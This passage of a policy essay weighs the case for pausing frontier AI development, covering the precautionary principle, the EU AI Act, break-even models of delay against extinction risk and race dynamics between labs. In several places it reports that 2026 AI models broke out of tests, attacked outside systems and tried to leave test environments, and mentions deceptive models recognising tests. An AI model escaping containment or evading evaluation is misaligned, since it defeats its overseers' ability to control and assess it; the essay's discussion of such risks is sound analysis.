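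This approach is useful for deciding which models deserve exceptional caution, but less useful for deciding how to exercise it, because a careless rival's system could also cause ruin. Neither a lab defending its model nor critics calling for a long pause can show with near-certainty that their choice is safe. Like maximin, the approach gives a clear answer only when one option carries most of the danger.

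### The published arguments about AI and international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the most ambitious legal case for applying precaution to AI. They accept that scientists disagree about the probability of extinction, but argue that uncertainty can't excuse inaction when the possible harm is so great. In their view, every state has a duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, because human rights law requires states to protect the right to life and the precautionary principle is already a general principle of international law.

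The first step is the weakest. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal scope is still debated, and courts have been cautious about it. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization declined to say whether the principle was part of general international law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held in a pulp mill dispute that a precautionary approach didn't by itself reverse the burden of proof. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, but it was discussing seabed mining. The reason for precaution applies beyond the environment, so extending the principle to AI is reasonable as a moral argument, but it is much less secure as a statement of existing law.

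Even if the duty exists, it belongs to states. It would let people complain that their government had failed to regulate a lab, and it would undermine the lab's claim that regulation must wait for proof. But a government might be able to fulfil the duty through compulsory inspections, without requiring a pause.

Critics of precaution have made their case for longer. In 2019, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argued that applying the principle to AI would hold back economic growth and social progress. They wanted governments to allow new uses of AI and correct problems as they appeared. That is sensible for correctable harms, such as a faulty program for sorting job applications, but it doesn't address a harm that leaves nobody to correct it. The legal scholar John McGinnis had already considered existential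 risk in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He opposed regulating AI to prevent that risk, partly because less scrupulous developers might then take the lead, and preferred public support for research into safe AI. His argument adds the last column to the table, and its strength depends on how those developers would respond.

Ethics Unwrapped, writing in early 2025, concludes that the precautionary principle is probably of little help. It finds the threat serious enough, but doubts that scientists know enough about it to meet the principle's minimum standard of evidence. It also objects that the principle adds no certainty to comparing risks and benefits. The doubt about evidence is weaker now that AI agents have repeatedly broken out of tests. And the principle is only meant to guide people who have to act without certainty. Ethics Unwrapped ends by conceding that "better safe than sorry" isn't bad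 advice when experts talk of an apocalypse.

### Whether the EU AI Act is precautionary

According to Ethics Unwrapped, the European Union has applied the precautionary principle to AI through its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, and the AI Liability Directive. The European Commission dropped the proposed directive in 2025, so it never became law. Druzin and colleagues say that the Act doesn't directly address the risk of human extinction. Both descriptions can be true because the Act is precautionary only about some dangers and only in some senses.

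The EU AI Act bans certain uses of AI that legislators consider an unacceptable risk to people, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. A regulator needn't prove that a particular system has hurt anyone. For high-risk uses, such as choosing whom to hire, the provider must show that its system meets the Act's requirements before selling it. This resembles the Wingspread Statement, since the law demands action and puts much of the burden of proof on the company. High-risk systems must also have a way for people to stop them, although Druzin and colleagues doubt how well that would work in practice.

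The Act's rules most relevant to frontier development cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. This is a precautionary default, like toxicologists' practice of dividing a dose found acceptable in animals by 100 before applying it to people. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at exactly that threshold, but regulators need some assumption until they have better information, and a company may present evidence that its model is an exception. The Act's preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems in keeping models under human control, so legislators had considered at least part of how AI could cause human extinction.

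The response is mild, requiring the company to test the model, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties follow the Rio Declaration in not accepting uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. They also try to match the measure to the threat, which is consistent with Steel's approach. Maximin would instead compare the worst outcomes and might well forbid the largest models. Taleb and his colleagues want near-certainty of safety where ruin is possible, which these duties don't require.

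The Act also generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Commission can later restrict or recall a model on sale in Europe, but the Act gives it no general power to forbid a training run in advance.

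## What delay costs, and how to weigh it against the danger

A government with the power to halt a training run would also have to consider the people the halt might harm. About 170,000 people die every day (Bostrom 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*), and some of them might live if AI produced cures sooner. They haven't agreed to a pause, just as the public hasn't agreed to the risks of frontier development.

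Amodei feels the harm of delay personally. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, though this is a forecast and his company sells AI.

AI has sped up the early stages of drug research. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories used to spend months or years working out. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the biological target and design the molecule for a drug against a fatal lung disease. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 millilitres more air on average after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out about 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but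 the trial was too small and short to show that the drug helps patients live longer.

Later stages of medical research are harder to speed up, because researchers have to wait and see what happens to patients. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of general human ability would reduce death rates quickly, since new treatments need long trials and then have to reach people around the world. Nearly five million children die before the age of five each year, mostly from causes that medicine can already prevent or treat, so discovery isn't always the obstacle. A pause in frontier development would let medical researchers keep using existing models, so patients would lose only what the next models would have added.

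### A break-even sum

We can compare the cost of delay with the danger by measuring both in lives. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year, or 0.76 per cent. Suppose that advanced AI would end all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 62 million lives. It would break even if

reduction in the chance of extinction × 8.2 billion = 62 million

which means that the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by 0.76 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.24 per cent.

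No AI system will end every death on the day it arrives, so this figure heavily favors the case for speed. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, a year's delay would break even at 0.076 percentage points. A six-week delay, like Anthropic's, would break even at about one in 11,500, and even that assumes one company's delay would hold up cures everywhere.

The answer also depends on what we count:

| What we count | Reduction in extinction risk needed to justify a one-year delay |
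|---|---|
| Lives, if AI ends all deaths | 0.76 percentage points |
| Lives, if AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.076 points |
| Years of life, if AI gives each person it saves 10 more years | 0.19 points |
| Years of life, if AI lets everyone live another 1,400 years | 0.76 points |
| All future generations for a billion years | 0.0000001 points |

The third row is lower than the first because most people who die are old. Ten more years for each of 62 million people is 620 million years of life, while extinction would take about 40 years from each of 8.2 billion people. Much longer lifespans would only bring the figure back to 0.76, because extinction would take the extra centuries from everyone too. If AI would also remove a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, such as engineered pandemics, the figure rises by about 0.1 points. Counting the illness and poverty that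 AI could have relieved during the year would raise it further.

Whether a year's delay could achieve such a reduction depends on the size of the danger. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, safety researchers would have to remove about one-thirteenth of it to reach 0.76 points, which seems quite possible. If the chance is 1 per cent, they would have to remove about three-quarters of it. If it is below 0.76 per cent, even removing all of it wouldn't make up for the delay, assuming AI would end all deaths. Someone who thinks the danger is tiny and the cures are close can therefore reasonably oppose a pause.

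The calculation also varies from person to person. A healthy 20-year-old has roughly a 0.07 per cent chance of dying this year, so on the same assumption she gains from the delay if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. An 85-year-old with a 9 per cent chance of dying would need a reduction of about 9 points. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier arrival, and that giving extra weight to the worst off therefore favours speed. This is a serious objection to any campaign for a pause led by young, healthy and comfortable people, although poor people would benefit from speed only if the cures reached them.

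### Bostrom's case for safety and his case for speed

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that someone who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed. Bostrom calculated that every second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies would lose the chance of more than ten trillion lives, even if they were all biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay would lose less than a billionth of the possible total, while extinction would lose all of it. By this standard, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

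*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, warns that people who want to maximise total wellbeing might accept human extinction if enough happy AI systems took our place. Anyone who uses vast future populations to argue for caution therefore has to explain whether those populations include AI systems.

Bostrom's 2026 paper considers only people who are alive now. He objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette stays safe, while everyone alive today will die without some medical breakthrough. He prefers to compare it with risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it works, they keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever, which gives them about 1,400 years. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, building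 it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If a successful system adds only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

These limits apply only when the choice is between building superintelligence immediately and never building it. A patient who would accept a 50 per cent risk of death rather than go without surgery would still wait a month for a surgeon whose patients die half as often. Bostrom therefore adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, if the danger falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best delay is about eight months when the danger starts at 20 per cent and more than nine years when it starts at 50 per cent. Very slow safety progress usually favours going ahead, because waiting gains little, and with very fast progress a short wait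 is enough.

One simplification makes short delays look much too costly. To give people an average of 40 more years, Bostrom assumes that one in 40 of them dies every year. That would be about 205 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the number who actually die. The assumption gives the right average but puts many deaths far too early. In his formula, the best time to launch comes when the danger has fallen to

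(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the danger. If we replace his 2.5 per cent for m₀ with the actual 0.76 per cent, the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best delay would be somewhat shorter, just under nine years if the rate rises to 1 per cent. Either way, his preference for haste in this case comes largely from the assumed death rate.

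Bostrom uses his more detailed model to argue for moving quickly until a superintelligent system is ready, then pausing for months or a few years before fully releasing it. He expects a "safety windfall" at that point, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. This assumes they can contain it while they study it. Several of 2026's most capable models broke into outside systems during tests, so the stage Bostrom considers best for a pause could also be the most dangerous.

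Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy. In a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, he added that he wouldn't endorse its standpoint all things considered, and that it may be one part of a more plausible view. A lab that quotes the 97 per cent figure as an acceptable risk is therefore misusing the paper.

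Concern for their own survival can also give people a reason to hurry. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of catastrophe of a few per cent, but that people who cared only about their own survival should accept even more. A lab's executives therefore can't reassure the public simply by saying that they would die in a catastrophe too.

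### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept to become much richer. He is an economist at Stanford, and in his main model AI raises economic growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year but carries a single chance of killing everyone at the start. The answer depends mostly on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives. Jones represents the value of a year of life as

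u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

where c is a person's consumption, ū is a constant and a higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If γ is 2 and we set today's average American consumption at 1, ū is 7. A year of life is then worth 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and could never exceed 7, even for someone with infinite wealth.

In Jones's model, the risk of extinction that people should accept for 10 per cent growth depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value. With γ close to 1, they should accept a 35 per cent risk. The limit falls to 4.9 per cent with γ at 2 and 1.9 per cent with γ at 3, and immediate infinite wealth would raise those two limits only to 7.1 and 2.6 per cent. Jones prefers the higher values of γ, partly because at 1 or below the model implies that people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite wealth.

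If AI halves the death rate as well as speeding up growth, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limits rise from 4.9 to 29 per cent and from 1.9 to 26.5 per cent. They rise because extra years of life keep their value even when extra wealth is worth almost nothing. A lab that promises only faster growth therefore has a weak case for risking extinction. A lab that could credibly promise to double lifespans would have a much stronger case, but no lab has evidence that its next model would come close to doing that.

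If AI brings only wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk. If AI also halves the death rate, giving more weight to the future raises the acceptable risk, to above 90 per cent in one of Jones's examples. Bostrom also gave the future enormous weight in his 2003 paper, but he reached the opposite conclusion because he assumed that a civilisation that waits will get the technology eventually. In Jones's model, a society that rejects AI never gets the longer lives. His high limits are therefore relevant to a permanent stop but of little use in judging a pause.

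Jones acknowledges that he leaves out investment in safety and that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported a programming error in those results. With the corrected code, pausing was best in some cases.

### Using a technology slowly while learning about it

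*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In its example, there is a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the technology by then can't go back to the old one. Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that none is coming. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls from 20 to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

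In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best policy is to let a few industries adopt the technology first and the rest follow as confidence grows. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows by 3.8 per cent, it should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower for the more promising technology because they assume that it does more damage when it goes wrong. Rapid growth also makes the long-run benefits so large that a short delay hardly reduces them. When the possible damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology faster.

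They also find that private companies adopt the technology too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. This supports outside limits on AI companies, but mainly limits on how people use AI. In their economic model, the technology improves at the same rate however few industries use it, so the results don't show that anyone should train new AI systems more slowly. The model also assumes that the economy still functions after a disaster. If a training run could cause a catastrophe by itself, restricting which industries use the finished system would come too late.

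Acemoglu and Lensman also assume in their model that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not it uses the technology. That may be true of some dangers, since researchers can study an AI model's hacking ability before the public has access. But a school may have to let its pupils use a chatbot to find out how it affects them. If people learn mainly from use and can reverse their mistakes, faster adoption may be safer because they find problems sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few industries could be a useful experiment.

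These models differ less in their arithmetic than in what they assume would happen without AI now. A pause looks terrible if it means that people never get longer lives, but like a small loss if they get them a year later with a better chance of surviving. The most relevant calculation for a temporary pause therefore includes waiting, as Bostrom's 2026 model does. With a realistic death rate, that model often supports a longer delay than his own figures suggest.

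### When waiting is worth it

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained the value of waiting, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. We can't restore a forest next year if we cut it down now, so leaving it standing keeps both choices open. Waiting therefore has option value if we may learn something useful in the meantime, even for someone who isn't especially cautious.

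Suppose a lab can train a powerful system now or in a year. There is a 5 per cent chance that its method has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe, worth −1,000. A safe system is worth 100 now or 90 in a year, because some people will die waiting for its benefits.

| | No flaw (95%) | Flaw (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then train | 90 | −1,000 | 35.5 |
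| Wait, learn the truth, train only if safe | 90 | 0 | 85.5 |
| Train now, if the damage is easy to repair | 100 | −20 | 94 |

Waiting to train is worthwhile only if the choice to train is irreversible and people learn something useful from the delay. If they learn nothing, waiting is worse than training now, because people die during the delay for no benefit. If waiting reveals a flaw, it is much better than training now. But if the lab could easily repair the damage, it should train now and learn from its mistake.

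Imperfect research can still justify the year's delay. If it has a chance d of revealing a flaw that exists, and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 35.5 + 50d. That is more than 45 whenever d is above 19 per cent, so a one-in-five chance of finding the flaw would be enough. But if the lab would train the system whatever the researchers reported, waiting would again be worth only 35.5.

Deaths during the delay are irreversible too. The example counts them in the drop from 100 to 90. If AI would prevent so many deaths that waiting reduced the value to 40 instead, even perfect information wouldn't justify the wait. Option value therefore doesn't justify every delay, but it is a reason to compare the two losses carefully.

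### What the time could be used for

Amodei thinks the 2023 proposal for a pause failed this test. He asks, "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period couldn't act coherently by themselves or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. Studying their dangers, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do break rules and attack computers, so researchers can investigate why. He believes that an extra year or two before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if researchers spent it on safety.

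He is largely right about experiments on models, but governments could have used a pause in 2023 to write laws, train inspectors and improve security at the labs, none of which required a dangerous model. His argument also becomes an excuse if labs can repeat it every year. In 2028 a developer may say that the models of 2026 were too primitive to teach anyone much. The answer is to ask what researchers can learn now, which is a lot. They can study why models try to leave their test environments, develop tests that a deceptive model can't recognise, and check whether a fix that works on one model still works on a slightly stronger one.

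Amodei's own estimates support a substantial delay. If AI would end all deaths, a two-year delay would break even by lowering the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points. He has put the chance of catastrophe between 10 and 25 per cent. If we treat that as the chance of extinction, two years of research would have to remove between 6 and 15 per cent of the danger, and anyone who expects research to reduce it "greatly" must expect a larger reduction. The required share rises because not every catastrophe he has in mind would kill everyone, though the fact that AI won't end all deaths lowers it.

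Critics of a pause fear that labs would waste it. A company could spend a year preparing for a larger training run and do no safety research. The short delays of 2026 are mildly reassuring, since OpenAI and Anthropic both used theirs to improve security. But neither company has shown that it would use a long pause to work on the harder problem of finding out why models try to escape.

One remedy is to make the length of a pause depend on test results. Bostrom models a developer that tests its system repeatedly, launching early if the tests go well and waiting longer if they don't. This does better than a fixed date, which can delay a safe system needlessly or let a dangerous one launch. Its success depends on how well the tests detect danger. In his model, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe passes any one test 80 per cent of the time, so a few passes are weak evidence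 of safety.

Progress could also jump when a pause ended. Suppose the computing power a lab can afford doubles every year. After a two-year pause on training, the lab could use four times as much in its next run, skipping the intermediate models that researchers would otherwise have studied. Bostrom lists this as one way a pause could backfire. This is a good objection to a pause that ends abruptly and has no rules for restarting. A regulator could limit the size of the first new training run and require tests before the next increase. Pacing largely avoids the problem because labs keep building models in small steps.

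Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent. Humanity would then lose every cure that advanced AI might have produced, and his and Jones's higher limits would become relevant. People who demand a pause can reduce this danger by saying what evidence would end the pause. The superintelligence statement of 2025 names conditions, but they could take decades to meet.

### Withholding a benefit and imposing a danger

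The break-even calculation treats a death that AI could have prevented as equal to a death that AI causes, which many people would reject. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, the 0.76 points for a year's delay fall to 0.076. The argument from delay therefore works only if the two are at least roughly equal, unless the danger is very small or the benefits are very large.

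Bostrom's comparison with surgery makes the equality look more natural than it is. A heart patient risks his own life for his own benefit, and he can refuse. If a surgeon operated on a whole town without asking, because most people were ill and the average resident would live longer, she would wrong the healthy people who wanted to be left alone. She would also wrong many of the sick, since they might have preferred to wait for a safer operation.

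Defenders of speed reasonably reply that a government that halts a lab is stopping others from helping the sick, not just failing to help them itself. Pulling away a rope that a stranger has thrown to a drowning man is much closer to killing him than failing to throw one. Those who impose restraint therefore owe the sick a justification.

But the reply assumes that the rescuer isn't endangering anyone else. Suppose an ambulance driver speeds through a crowded market to save his patient, and a policeman makes him slow down. If the patient dies, the policeman has prevented a rescue, but not one the patient had a right to, because it put dozens of strangers in serious danger. The patient may well have a right to a rescue that puts them in very slight danger, which is why we let ambulances drive faster than other traffic. So we still have to estimate the risk, but because of the moral difference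 between the two kinds of death, a lab needs more to justify going ahead than an expectation that more lives will be saved than lost.

A lab that insists failing to save people is as bad as killing them would also have to justify every dollar it spends that could have saved more lives elsewhere. Charity evaluators estimate that preventing malaria saves a life for around $5,000. At that price, the $81 billion that Anthropic raised would save about 16 million people, more than twice as many as would die because of a year's delay if AI prevented a tenth of deaths. Charities couldn't spend that much at that price, but they could spend some of it.

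Decker defends the gamble differently, arguing that we shouldn't fear extinction more than other risks because it would only rearrange deaths that were going to happen anyway. This can't be right as it stands, because the same is true of every murder, and a child who dies at 10 still loses most of a life. As a reader of his post points out, if the people alive now are the ones who matter, bringing forward all their deaths matters a great deal.

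People who want a pause can also make it less harmful to those who would lose by it. A government could exempt specialised medical systems such as AlphaFold, pay for faster clinical trials and deliver existing treatments to more of the people who need them. Nozick's principle of compensation might not require this, because it covers only disadvantages compared with the normal situation, and dying of an incurable disease is normal in this sense. But a society that asks sick people to wait longer for new treatments so that it can be safer has a strong reason to help them in the meantime.

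## Whether a lab may be asked to stop when rivals would continue

Even if a delay would do more good than harm, a lab can object that delaying alone would achieve nothing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to gu-log's *Anthropic Tears Up Its Own Safety Promise* (2026). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) that Elon Musk, who runs the lab xAI, also believes the race would go on without him.

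The excuse that rivals would continue combines three factual claims with a moral one. The factual claims are that rivals would catch up, that they would take less care, and that the lab's presence makes them behave better. The moral claim is that you may do something dangerous if somebody else would do it anyway.

### George the chemist

In a 1973 example, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines George, a newly qualified chemist with small children and poor health who can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the research will go on even if George refuses, and that the job will then go to a man with no such scruples, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

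A consequentialist will probably tell George to take the job, since his family will be better off and the weapons will arrive later. By the same reasoning, a lab should carry on if the world is safer with it in the race. But George delays the weapons only if he works with less zeal than the other man would. Similarly, a lab that stays in the race because its rivals are reckless has to be slower or safer than they are. If it matches their speed, its safeguards have to be good enough to make up for how much it speeds up the race.

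Bernard Williams thought consequentialists miss something even when they predict the results correctly. They hold George as responsible for what the keener man would do as for what George does himself. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, and Williams thought that expecting him to drop it whenever other people's plans make that useful was an attack on his integrity.

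This argument does little for a lab, because George hates the work, whereas the lab's founders chose it. It does help an employee who comes to believe that frontier development is wrong. She may resign even if someone more eager replaces her. Her resignation might also have effects that hiring a replacement doesn't undo. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with helping to make safety a mainstream concern.

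Jonathan Glover examined related excuses in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one bowl, each has clearly harmed somebody. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover thinks it absurd to conclude that no bandit did any harm. If several labs together created a grave danger, it would be just as absurd to excuse each one because its own share was small.

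A bandit could still say that if he had stayed home, his cousin would have come instead. Derek Parfit's example of two people who shoot a man at the same moment helps answer this excuse. Either bullet would have killed him, so neither person made a difference, but they have obviously done something wrong. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. If five labs are racing and any four would create the same danger, none can excuse itself by pointing to the other four.

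If an equally dangerous rival would take the lab's place, stopping alone would be useless, but the lab could still be wrong to continue. A burglar is still guilty even if another burglar was on his way to the same house.

The case changes if the keener chemist's weapons would kill thousands more people, because George's refusal then starts to look like protecting his own conscience at their expense. Bernard Williams accepted that results can sometimes decide the matter. In his companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 of 20 captives by shooting the other one himself, and Williams thought the consequentialist was probably right that he should. A lab's best defence is therefore that its work makes people safer, which depends on how its rivals behave.

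### Whether rivals would catch up and take less care

The claim that others would catch up if a single American lab stopped is largely true, since the leading labs are only a few months apart. Amodei thinks the leading US labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

The claim is much less certain for all the American labs together. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites the research group Epoch's finding that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The gap is that small partly because Chinese labs, as followers, train on the outputs of American models (distillation) and benefit from published techniques, cheaper data and sometimes theft. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times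 as much computing power as Chinese labs. That alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation lets Chinese labs make up about half of it.

If American labs slowed down, Chinese labs would have fewer new models to learn from and would probably slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that the US could slow its labs without an agreement with China and would probably keep its lead. If American labs stopped completely, Chinese labs could keep learning from the last American models until they caught up. They would then have nobody to follow, and Mowshowitz, in thezvi, doubts that they would push the frontier much further.

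These estimates are rough, and the evidence on distillation is scarce. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown in the US would do less to slow China, because Chinese labs would already be getting less help from American models. China also appears to be closest to the US in programming, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

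The evidence that rivals would take less care is mixed. In February 2025, according to Xataka's *El CEO de Anthropic avisa*, Amodei said that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek was the worst Anthropic had tested at withholding dangerous information about biological weapons. ChinaTalk reports some evidence that Chinese labs rush their models out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months. But an American lab that stopped would lose its place first to other American labs, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had break-ins. These labs can't all be right if each claims that the others are less careful.

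The pauses of autumn 2026 were a small test of how rivals respond. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during OpenAI's 11-day pause, and two more models on 9 November. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last, Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. No lab visibly waited for another. But labs usually finish most of a model's training well before they release it, so these releases don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of a pause.

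Training schedules would be better evidence, but Tech Trenches points out that only Anthropic knows when it had planned to start pretraining and when it will start. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that the company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei admits will make up some of the lost time. A longer delay earlier in the year is more informative. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead. This suggests that waiting can weaken a lab's position, but not that the delay made anyone else less safe.

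### The race to the top

Anthropic's case for staying in the race also relies on the claim that it improves its rivals' behavior. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". He means that when one lab adopts a responsible practice, it attracts staff and customers, and its rivals copy the practice to keep up. He isn't referring to a race to build safe AI before somebody else builds an unsafe system. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

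There is some independent evidence that rivals may follow when one lab commits to a safety measure. Anthropic published the first version of its scaling policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which also influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union. After Anthropic promised in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would too.

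Practices that might slow a lab down or expose its secrets have spread less well. According to Mowshowitz, the labs have let evaluators in but haven't given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, writing for the AI policy group GovAI, fear that other companies will use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If competition leads labs to copy one another's good practices, it may also lead them to copy bad ones.

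Critics also object that each careful lab speeds up AI development. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top on safety, and so encourages others to do both. Amodei thinks the leading company has the most influence on its rivals' safety practices, but admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He also says that a company can have some of this influence without leading, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason not to lead.

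Whether a careful lab reduces the risk by staying in the race depends partly on how its presence affects its own caution and its rival's. Suppose the careful lab's first superintelligent system would have a 4 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careless rival's would have a 10 per cent chance. If the careful lab stops, the risk is 10 per cent. If it stays and each lab is equally likely to finish first, the risk is 7 per cent. But if competition makes both labs hurry, raising their figures to 6 and 14 per cent, the risk is 10 per cent, the same as if the careful lab had stopped. If the careful lab's example instead makes the rival more careful, cutting the rival's figure to 6 per cent, and neither lab hurries, the risk is 5 per cent.

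Nobody knows how much Anthropic has raised or lowered the danger. Safety frameworks and evaluators have probably reduced it somewhat, but Anthropic has also become one of the leaders in a race that Amodei now considers too fast. Its record doesn't show that the world is safer because it joined, so it can't use that claim to dismiss a demand that it slow down.

### Asking one lab and asking all of them

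Suppose two labs, A and B, can each slow down or race. The table shows A's results under two sets of invented values, with higher numbers being better for A. B's results are the same with the labs' roles swapped.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** A slows | 3 | 0 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** A races | 4 | 1 |
| **Stag hunt:** A slows | 3 | 0 |
| **Stag hunt:** A races | 2 | 1 |

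In a prisoner's dilemma between labs A and B, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and each gets a payoff of 1. If outsiders persuade only A to slow, A's payoff falls to 0 and B's rises to 4. If a law makes both slow, each gets 3. Each lab therefore has a reason to accept a limit that binds both, even though it wouldn't slow down alone.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Rousseau, in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Here A prefers to slow if B does, and races only because it fears that B won't. Assurance that the other will slow is enough for each lab, so they don't need a penalty for cheating. With these values, A should slow if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to slow.

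Which of these games the labs are playing depends on how much they would gain by coming first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that the gain is smaller than people think. If AI improved itself overnight from slightly above human ability to something vastly greater, its builders would have no chance to correct it, and coming first would be a disaster for them too. If it improves gradually, whoever comes second can steal the technology and catch up. This is a good reason to think the race is closer to a stag hunt, but the argument is weaker for cases in between, where a few months' lead in hacking might let one country do lasting damage to another. Investors may also reward the leading lab even when the race makes everyone less safe.

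The table leaves out everyone except the labs. If A slows alone, it may lose customers to B while the public becomes safer, because one fewer lab is hurrying. In that case, A's commercial loss doesn't justify exposing strangers to a grave risk. To use the moral excuse, A has to show that slowing alone would put the public in more danger. That may be true if the only careful lab halts for a long time, but it's hard to believe if a lab spends a few weeks on security.

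A lab whose only objection is that its rivals would continue should support a rule that binds them all. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic's own logic should have led it to push harder for regulation. Amodei has since moved in that direction, saying that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. But Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October. Under that bill, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. That power is much narrower than the speed limit Amodei proposed six weeks later.

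### Pledges to slow if others do

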